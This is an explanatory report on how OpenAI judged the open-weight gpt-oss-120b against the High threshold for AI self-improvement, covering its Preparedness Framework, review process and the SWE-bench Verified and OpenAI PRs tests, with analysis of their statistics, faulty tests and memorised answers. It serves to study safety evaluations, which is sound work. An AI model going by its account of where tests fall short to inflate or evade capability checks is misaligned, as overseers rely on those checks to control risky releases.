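# How OpenAI judged gpt-oss on AI self-improvement

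## The model, the threshold and the verdict

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are language models that the American company OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. They are open-weight models: anyone can download their trained parameters, run them on their own hardware and modify them. Before the release OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, for three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's name for the ability to speed up AI research is AI self-improvement, since a system that accelerates the field also accelerates the making of its own successors. The company reported that gpt-oss-120b fell below High, the level of this ability at which its safety policy calls for extra precautions.

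A mistake in such a judgement is harder to repair for an open-weight model than for one that a company runs on its own servers. If a model behind ChatGPT turns out to be more capable than OpenAI thought, the company can add filters or withdraw it. It can do neither once people have copies of the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models, acknowledges this in its introduction and is the main public record of how the company reached its verdict.

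### The two models and their closed relatives

gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, but only a small part of them works at any moment. Each of its 36 layers contains 128 sub-networks, or "experts", and a router picks four of them for each token (a word or a piece of one), so that about 5.1 billion parameters are active per token. OpenAI compressed most of the parameters to a little over four bits each. The whole model then takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, which puts it within reach of a university group or a small company. gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and runs on machines with 16 GB of memory. Both models read and write text only. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

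OpenAI first trained the models on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It then used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers, to teach them to write out a chain of thought before answering and to use tools such as a web browser and a Python interpreter. OpenAI describes these techniques as similar to the ones behind o3, its strongest reasoning model that spring. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), describes the process as similar to the one used for the smaller o4-mini. By either account, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models in much the same way as its commercial products, so it is natural to compare them.

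Users can set the models to low, medium or high reasoning with a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A higher setting produces a longer chain of thought, which takes more computation. The setting affects scores so much that a gpt-oss score means little without it. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, gpt-oss-120b without tools answered 50.4% of the questions correctly at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

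Throughout the model card, OpenAI compares gpt-oss with o3, o4-mini and o3-mini. All three reason before they answer, and they are closed models, which OpenAI offers only through its own products and programming interface. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 and the other two in April. On general benchmarks gpt-oss-120b falls between o3-mini and o4-mini, usually nearer to o4-mini. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it scored 80.1%, against 77.0% for o3-mini, 81.4% for o4-mini and 83.3% for o3. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that gpt-oss-120b matches or exceeds o4-mini at competitive programming on the site Codeforces. The model card, which is the document that bears on safety, shows it with a slightly lower rating than o4-mini, 2622 against 2719.

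### What counts as High

OpenAI judges its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It first published the policy in December 2023, according to its 2026 post on cyber capabilities. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, applied to gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI must measure for every covered release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, described the Tracked Categories as areas where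 the company already had mature evaluations.

In the first version, AI self-improvement was part of a broader category, Model Autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to act alone over long periods and to copy itself and survive without human help. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in that category, because it was better at coding and research engineering. But OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports that it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, the kind of work required for a High rating.

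Version 2 separated self-improvement from the rest of Model Autonomy. OpenAI said that self-improvement poses a distinct danger, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that outsiders and perhaps the company itself would find hard to track. It also said that research ability and autonomy require different tests. The remaining parts of Model Autonomy became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not have to measure for each release, because it considered their threat models too immature. The new version also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, which had played no part in decisions, leaving two thresholds, High and Critical.

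For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The fixed year matters because researchers in 2025 already worked with AI tools. If OpenAI measured each new model against how researchers worked the year before, a series of modest gains could add up to a large one without any single model reaching High.

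This definition describes a change in what a company's staff can get done and includes no benchmark score. To apply it literally, OpenAI would have to estimate how much more its researchers achieve with a model than they did without it, then compare that gain with the gain from hiring several hundred good engineers. (The number of researchers is a guess, but OpenAI would have to make the same kind of comparison whatever the number.) Measuring the effect on OpenAI's own staff is also odd for an open-weight model, since most of its users work elsewhere.

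A model reaches the Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs would be enough. The early sign is an AI agent that performs as a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, taking a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

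*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 forum critique, objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months count as "several". It also argues that the speed test triggers too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress. That figure is about right, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 35 months of progress. Nobody suggested that gpt-oss was close to Critical, but the complaint about vague terms also applies to High, because OpenAI did not specify how to tell when a model has become the equivalent of a mid-career engineer.

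The vagueness has since become more pressing. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, according to the company, its AI agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. That figure measures the agents' labour, so it cannot be compared directly with the High threshold, which concerns how much more the researchers accomplish. But it does show how quickly a threshold written as a forecast became relevant to daily operations. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, after early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

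### What a High rating would have required

OpenAI requires both safeguards against misuse and a High standard of security before it offers the public a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. For a High rating in AI self-improvement, the table of thresholds lists only one specific requirement, the security controls, which include strict limits on who inside the company can reach the model, multi-factor authentication, separation of networks and workloads, round-the-clock monitoring of security logs, penetration testing and independent audits. OpenAI presents the High level here mostly as an early warning. By the time a model reaches it, the company wants to have made real progress on the safety research and security that a Critical model would require. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

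Security controls of this sort exist largely to stop outsiders from stealing a model, so they make no sense for weights that OpenAI itself publishes. The framework does not forbid releasing the weights of a model rated High for self-improvement, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could have done so and still met its own security standard. Crossing the High threshold means tighter security for a closed model, but it would probably have prevented the release of gpt-oss-120b.

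### From test scores to a decision

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer externally, and it lists releasing a model's weights as a change that can warrant a new assessment.

1. OpenAI runs its scalable evaluations. These are automated tests that serve as proxies for a capability threshold. Each has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that signals that the model may have reached the capability in question.
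2. Staff compile the results, with anything that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report.
3. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence.
4. If SAG wants more evidence, it recommends a deep dive: a slower check on whether the automated results are right, such as probing by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator.
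5. SAG sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse the outcome.

In Step 1, OpenAI tries to bring out the model's full abilities, because a model that does poorly on a weak test may look safer than it is. It aims to use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses test questions. OpenAI also says testers should have the same access that outsiders will have, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) if the company plans to release the weights. Even then, it treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get a model to do.

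The indicative thresholds do not settle whether a model has High capability. When a model crosses one, SAG still weighs all the evidence, including how sound each test is, to decide whether the model is High. When a model stays below them, SAG may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend nothing further, so an assessment can consist entirely of automated tests. Its conclusion then depends on how well these proxies track the actual capability, and the deep dives, which are meant to check this, are optional for any given model.

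SAG is an advisory body, and its independence is also limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation.

### The verdict on gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI reported that the default gpt-oss-120b, meaning the model as released to the public, "does not reach our indicative thresholds" for a High rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI also tested versions it had fine-tuned to be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity, but it did not do this for self-improvement.

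The sentence establishes only that the model scored below a set of indicative thresholds on automated tests. OpenAI inferred from this that the model would not help researchers as much as an engineer would. For one of the biology tests, the card gives the indicative threshold as 36.4%, the score of a strong human expert. The text of its self-improvement section gives no such number, so readers cannot tell how far below the thresholds the model scored.

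The card also does not describe a SAG decision on self-improvement. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under version 2, that SAG had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached High in any category. The gpt-oss card, by contrast, mentions SAG only in connection with the fine-tuned biology and cybersecurity versions. SAG may well have looked at the self-improvement results too, since the framework provides for it to review a Capabilities Report on every covered model.

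In a two-sentence summary of the self-improvement results, OpenAI reports that the gpt-oss models "do not demonstrate improved performance" on the relevant software engineering and AI research tasks, and that o3 and o4-mini remain the highest-scoring models on all the benchmarks. These comparisons place gpt-oss behind the other two models but don't show how close any of them comes to matching a research engineer.

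In April, OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the two models were competent at well-specified coding tasks, but that such tasks are much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant. Both models did poorly on more open-ended tests, which suggested to OpenAI that they lacked the capabilities for High. The case for gpt-oss-120b relies on this judgement. If o3 and o4-mini fell short in April, and gpt-oss-120b did no better on the same kinds of test in August, then it falls short too. That is reasonable as far as the tests go, but any weakness in the April judgement carries over to the August one.

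### The tests, and how to read their scores

Three tests support the verdict, each built around its own question.

- **SWE-bench Verified:** can a model fix a reported problem in public software, given only the code and a description of the problem?
- **OpenAI PRs:** can a model reproduce pull requests, the sets of code changes that OpenAI's own employees submitted for review?
- **PaperBench:** can a model replicate recent AI research papers from scratch?

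OpenAI had used five tests for o3 and o4-mini, including these three. It did not report gpt-oss results on MLE-bench, a test built from machine-learning competitions, but it included MLE-bench in its GPT-5 results two days later.

All three tests require a model to take actions, but a language model on its own produces only text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. A rollout is one complete run of this loop, from the first instruction to the finished work that the graders assess. A score depends on both the model and its scaffold. A capable model can fail by formatting a tool command incorrectly, and OpenAI suspected that a similar problem was behind a low score for o3-mini.

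The usual way to report the results is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Because luck plays a part in any one attempt, testers often run several independent rollouts per task and average them. Suppose a test consists of four programs, each with one bug, and a model gets four rollouts on each. It repairs the first program in all four rollouts, the second in two, the third in one and the fourth in none. Then

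$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{4}{4} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{0}{4}\right) \approx 0.44,$$

or 44%. A more lenient measure, pass@4, counts a program as solved if any of the four rollouts succeeds, and on the same results it gives 75%. Which of the two says more about research help depends on how cheaply people can check the answers. A team with a reliable automatic check can run the model four times and keep the version that works, while a team that has to read every attempt by hand will care more about the 44%.

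Averaging over rollouts reduces the effect of luck on the estimate for these four programs, but it doesn't correct for the choice of programs, which might happen to be easy ones. OpenAI warned of this problem in April when describing the error margins on its own scores. Those margins reflect variation between attempts at the same problems but leave out much of the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow on a small test.

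## SWE-bench Verified: repairing public software

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in public Python software and programmers have since fixed. A model's score is the share it fixes. OpenAI screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the benchmark no longer worked as a test of its best models.

### How a bug report becomes a task

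The problems come from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A bug report or feature request there is called an issue, and a programmer submits a fix as a pull request. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Each problem starts from the code as it was before the fix.

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the old code. It sees neither the pull request nor the tests that will grade its work.
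2. Working through its scaffold, it searches the code and edits files until it has a patch, a set of changes that it thinks will solve the problem.
3. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken something else.
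4. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a good example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls the function on that expression and checks the result, so the model can repair the function in any way that works.

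Many of the original tasks were less fair. One, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, was about a function that ignored its `copy` setting. The issue did not mention a deprecation warning, but to pass, a model had to add one with the exact wording that the project's developers chose while discussing their own fix.

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to find such cases. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and rated how unclear the description was and how unfair the tests were from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or if it had another major fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longer ones as it could and choosing the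 rest at random.

GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Scores rose partly because the new mix of tasks was easier, but they also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. The original benchmark had underestimated models' abilities, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating them.

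### How OpenAI ran the test

OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own computers. It did not explain what was wrong with the other 23, but such omissions are common. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations of AI models, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably, for example because their tests need network access. Leaving them out changed one model's score by a tenth of a point.

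The measure is pass@1. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI used an internal scaffold for repeatedly editing and debugging files, and averaged four attempts per task. It did not say which scaffold gpt-oss used or how many attempts it got. The gpt-oss card's sentence about o3 and o4-mini also appears in the previous month's *ChatGPT agent* system card, so OpenAI probably reused it without adding the new models. Elsewhere in the gpt-oss card, OpenAI mentions testing coding with a terminal tool similar to the one in Codex CLI, its command-line coding program, but does not say whether the SWE-bench scores came from that tool, the internal scaffold or both.

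The missing detail could matter more than the differences between the models. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a custom scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools and 57.6% with its developer's scaffold. Anyone can build a better scaffold for gpt-oss too.

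### The scores

The numbers below come from the coding results chart near the front of OpenAI's model card and from a table of gpt-oss scores by reasoning effort.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | not stated | 69.1% |
| o4-mini | not stated | 68.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | high | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 52.6% |
| o3-mini | not stated | 49.3% |
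| gpt-oss-120b | low | 47.9% |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved gpt-oss-120b's score by 14.5 points, about twice its remaining gap to o3. Model size made surprisingly little difference at medium and high effort. gpt-oss-20b, which has less than a fifth of the parameters, finished 1.7 points behind at high effort and slightly ahead at medium, with 53.2%.

In the chart, o3 is one point above o4-mini, but in the self-improvement section of the same document OpenAI writes that all models performed similarly, with o4-mini "just one percentage point higher" than o3. That section gives no scores that would resolve the discrepancy. OpenAI may have used separate runs or different versions of the models. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, for instance, reports 71% for a "helpful-only" o3, a version that does not refuse requests.

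A difference of one point is about five tasks, too few to show which of the two models is better. The discrepancy matters more for gpt-oss because, if the two parts of the card use different runs, the 62.4% in the chart may not be the figure OpenAI used to judge self-improvement. "Similarly" is also a loose description of models almost seven points apart.

### How much of the gap could be luck

Suppose OpenAI had drawn a different 477 tasks of the same kind. The score would have come out somewhat higher or lower, and the standard error estimates by how much. For a model that solves 62.4% of the tasks with one attempt at each, it is

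$$\sqrt{\frac{0.624 \times 0.376}{477}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. Averaging several attempts per task would make it a little smaller.

gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini by 5.7 points, or about 27 tasks. o4-mini's own standard error is about 2.1 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 3.1$$

points, and the gap is about 1.85 times that. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The lead over o3-mini, 13.1 points, is about four standard errors and almost certainly real. The 1.7 points between the two gpt-oss models could easily be chance.

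But the results are not independent, because both models attempted the same tasks, and only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed contribute to the gap. If their successes were independent, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini would differ on about 217 of the 477 tasks. Models with such similar training probably differ on far fewer. If, for example, o4-mini alone solved 60 tasks and gpt-oss-120b alone solved 33, the gap would still be 27 tasks, but its standard error would fall from about 15 tasks to fewer than 10, which would put the gap at 2.8 standard errors. This paired comparison requires the results for each task, and OpenAI published only the totals.

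The uncertainty matters little for the safety verdict. OpenAI claimed only that gpt-oss did not improve on its earlier models, and even by the cruder calculation, gpt-oss-120b is unlikely to have been truly ahead of o4-mini under these test conditions.

### Tests that reject good patches and accept bad ones

More tasks or more attempts would not help if the hidden tests are wrong. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

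- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one particular implementation. A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request had fixed three separate issues, and the task described only one of them.
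- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not audit. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, after reading 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. Because of the faults, gpt-oss-120b's score of 62.4% may be too low. In the extreme case, where the model failed all 82 tasks only because of faulty tests, removing those tasks would raise its score to about 75%.

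Other tests are too lenient. One reason, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), is that the grading software runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a distant part of the program and still pass. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the software that reads the test results. These changes exposed 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly passed and altered 11 of 45 places on the public leaderboard.

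In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further, writing tests for code that the existing ones did not reach, then generating plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's tasks. Of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems, 19.78% now failed, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If gpt-oss-120b's passing patches failed at the same rate, its score would be about 50%, though this is a rough estimate because the rate varies between systems. Brand and Denain point out that added tests can also reject correct patches if only the original human fix can pass them.

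### Remembered solutions

The issues, fixes and tests are all public, and companies train models on public code. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it warned that models had probably been trained on some of the answers. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and the training data for gpt-oss runs up to June 2024, so it could include any of them.

By 2026 OpenAI had direct evidence of this in later models. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited both when given only the ID number of a task from Django, a framework for building websites. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its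 chain of thought mentioned a setting that the tests required but the issue did not, and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks the models had memorised. Memorisation can also be partial, since a model that remembers which file a fix changed still has to write the fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) treats recall of a file, of the reasoning behind a repair and of the patch itself as separate grades of evidence. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file from memory up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and up to 53% on outside material. The difference points to memorisation, but the 53% suggests that models can often work out a likely file name without having seen the task.

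*Cross-Context Verification* also cites a manual review which found that, for 32.67% of successful patches, the issue or its comments contained a solution. Brand and Denain do not count this as a defect, because people who report bugs in real projects often suggest a fix.

OpenAI did not include gpt-oss in its memory test. If gpt-oss-120b remembered some of the fixes, its 62.4% score overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar code, and the finding that it is below High would be more secure. The comparison with the closed models is harder to interpret, because o3 and o4-mini may owe part of their lead to remembering more of the fixes. OpenAI's private test is less exposed to this problem because it is built from the company's own pull requests.

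### Would the projects accept the patches?

A patch can pass every test and still be one that no project would want. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models.

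The maintainers also judged 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 points lower on average than the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected around half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different code or failed to solve the problem.

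METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on. Still, correcting this many problems takes up some of the time an assistant is meant to save. METR did not test gpt-oss, so readers cannot simply subtract the 24-point gap from its score.

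The maintainers also looked at a few of the rejected patches and found a valid one for only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% may be so much higher because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that o3 kept failing, and because its engineers looked for faults in the tasks, whereas METR's maintainers asked whether they would accept a particular patch.

### What became of the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI judged that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the answers. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement.

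OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. A repaired edition followed in October. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the repair fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and the leading systems now solve almost all of the tasks that remain.

Other companies kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card, lists 95% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the 95% covers all 500 tasks, Fable 5 failed only about 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorised the answers or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too severe. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes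 that for an earlier model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic looked for tasks with signs of memorisation and excluded them from its headline scores.

### How close the tasks come to research engineering

Most of the tasks are small. The developers who screened them estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. By Brand and Denain's count, the human fixes for the shortest tasks changed five lines of code on average, and only three tasks in the benchmark would take more than four hours. The estimates may be optimistic. When METR had engineers try four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Even so, few of the tasks in the benchmark seem likely to take more than a morning.

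The benchmark also covers a narrow range of work. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and almost half come from Django. Research engineers at OpenAI do fix bugs, often in Python, and a model that did this reliably would save them time. But SWE-bench Verified doesn't test their work building new systems, running training experiments that can take days, or finding out why a result looks wrong when nobody has reported the fault. Its score also doesn't measure how much faster a team works with the model's help, which trials of developer productivity try to measure directly.

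In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench to track the Medium level of Model Autonomy and cautioned that the test covered only a narrow part of even that level. By the time of gpt-oss, OpenAI was using the same test to help judge whether a model had reached High. The test is better suited to ruling High out than to establishing it, because a model could fix nearly every small bug and still be a poor research engineer. gpt-oss-120b failed 37.6% of the tasks, and faulty tests can account for less than half of those failures. This is reasonable evidence that the model is less reliable than a strong mid-career engineer on short coding jobs, though OpenAI never measured how many of the tasks such an engineer would solve.

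## OpenAI PRs: repeating the company's own code changes

OpenAI's second test, OpenAI PRs, measures whether models can repeat code changes made by the company's own employees, whereas SWE-bench Verified covers public software that has little to do with OpenAI. The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini. The tasks come from the workplace that the High threshold describes, but OpenAI has published too little about them for outsiders to check the result.

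### How a pull request becomes a task

OpenAI wants to know when models will be able to do the job of one of its research engineers, and it uses this test to track progress towards that point. Each rollout has three steps:

1. OpenAI sets one of its code repositories to its state before the employee's pull request and gives the model a written description of the change.
2. The model edits the files, using command-line tools and Python.
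3. Hidden unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour, run on the result. The rollout succeeds only if every test for that task passes.

People wrote the prompts, tests and "hints", but OpenAI does not explain what the hints contain or whether the models saw them. In April, OpenAI ran the evaluation without web access because it worried that its internal code might leak onto the internet.

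OpenAI has not published any of the tasks, so the following pull request is invented. Suppose a company spends weeks training a language model and every hour saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. When a machine fails, training restarts from the latest checkpoint. An engineer notices that each restart also goes back to the beginning of the training data, so the model trains on the same text again. The engineer writes a pull request that saves the position in the data with each checkpoint, so that training resumes from there.

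To turn this into a task, OpenAI would restore the code from before the fix. The prompt might ask the model to make the code save its position, restart correctly and still load old checkpoints that have no position. One hidden test might check that a restarted run reads the same text as an uninterrupted one, and another that an old checkpoint still loads. A third might repeat the restart with eight machines sharing the data. The prompt doesn't mention this setup, but it is clear from the existing code. A model that overlooked it would pass the other two tests but get no credit.

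Someone writing a prompt for a test, unlike a user reporting a bug, can make sure it includes everything needed to pass the hidden tests. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone checked its prompts for this. It also mentions only task-specific tests, with no equivalent of the pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench Verified. In the invented example, a model could fix the restarts, break the code that copies checkpoints to a backup server, and still pass.

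### A gap of two points

In April, OpenAI reported scores of 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini, both for the versions it was about to launch. The text of the gpt-oss card gives only the gap between the gpt-oss models and o4-mini. If o4-mini still scored 39%, the gpt-oss models scored about 37%. This is an estimate, because OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that scores for models already on the market may differ slightly from those at launch. The gpt-oss card gives a single gap for both gpt-oss models, so the smaller one apparently did about as well as the larger, much as it did on SWE-bench Verified.

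OpenAI does not report the number of tasks or any error bars. The standard error of the gap can still be written in terms of the unknown number of tasks, *n*. With scores of 39% and 37%, one attempt per task and independent results, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39 \times 0.61 + 0.37 \times 0.63}{n}} \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

That is about 7 points for 100 tasks and 3 points for 500. The evaluation would need around 4,500 tasks for a two-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, or about 1,900 if the two models had the same result on four-fifths of the tasks. It probably has far fewer, because people had to write a prompt and tests for each task. gpt-oss-120b could be slightly better than o4-mini at this kind of work, or several points worse.

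A minority of the test's tasks were also graded incorrectly until OpenAI fixed the error, which it disclosed in April. OpenAI estimated that the fix might have raised older models' scores by one to five points. It applied the fix from o3-mini onwards, so this error should not affect the comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini. But only OpenAI could have found the error, and its effect was potentially larger than the gap between those two models' scores.

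### Which system edited the files?

In April, OpenAI wrote that "the agent" edits the files in the second step. In the gpt-oss card, it wrote that "ChatGPT agent" edits them. ChatGPT agent is a product that OpenAI released in July 2025 and that can use websites as well as run code. Taken literally, the later wording would mean that the gpt-oss score belongs to a different system.

More likely, OpenAI copied the text. The product's name first appears in this step in the system card for ChatGPT agent itself, where it makes sense. The same sentence later appears in the cards for gpt-oss and GPT-5, and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* and *5.2 Codex* system cards, both for models specialised in coding. Something similar may have happened in 2026. A commenter in the forum discussion *GPT-5.5 released* noticed that the self-improvement part of the GPT-5.5 card looked like a copy of the one for GPT-5.4,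 including the older model's name.

Another possibility is that OpenAI ran gpt-oss inside the scaffold it had built for ChatGPT agent. The card's description of this test doesn't settle this and also leaves out the reasoning effort, the number of attempts per task and any limit on time or computation. Reasoning effort made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, so it could easily change the score here by more than the two-point gap.

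OpenAI suspected that o3-mini scored low on this test partly because of wrongly formatted tool commands, so the set-up has probably distorted a result before. The gpt-oss models have their own message format, called harmony, and OpenAI tells developers that they must use it properly to get the best out of the models. In a long conversation, for example, the software should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI designed the format and presumably followed its own instructions, but mistakes would be easy to make in a scaffold built for a different model.

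### What a pass shows about engineering work

To pass, a model has to find its way around a private codebase, understand what someone wanted and write code that works, which research engineers do often. This is probably harder on OpenAI's code than on a public project such as Django, because the training data includes many programs that use Django but should contain little or nothing about OpenAI's internal libraries. A human assistant would also find those libraries confusing at first, but could ask colleagues and would learn them over a few months, so the score is closer to a measure of how a newcomer would do on the first day.

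The task leaves out much of the difficult work in the invented example. Before anyone could write the prompt, somebody had to notice that the model's error rate dropped suspiciously after every restart, trace this to the repeated text and decide that a repair was worth an afternoon. After the repair, somebody had to find out whether training had improved, which the unit tests don't check. OpenAI has a separate test of diagnosis, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but did not report results on it for gpt-oss.

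Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI has since described a similar division of labour among its own staff, in which researchers use agents to write code and run experiments while people set the priorities and assess the results. OpenAI PRs covers writing code but, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't require a model to run a research experiment.

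Unit tests also restrict which pull requests can become tasks. They work well for a change whose effect a computer can check quickly, such as the repaired restart, but badly for a new training method whose benefits appear only after a week on hundreds of processors. OpenAI lists the evaluation under "Real world ML research tasks", but it does not explain how it selected the pull requests or which repositories they came from, so some could concern ordinary software, such as website code. OpenAI also does not estimate how long the original changes took. In April, it estimated that real machine-learning research projects take between a month and more than a year, and a single pull request is normally a small part of such a project.

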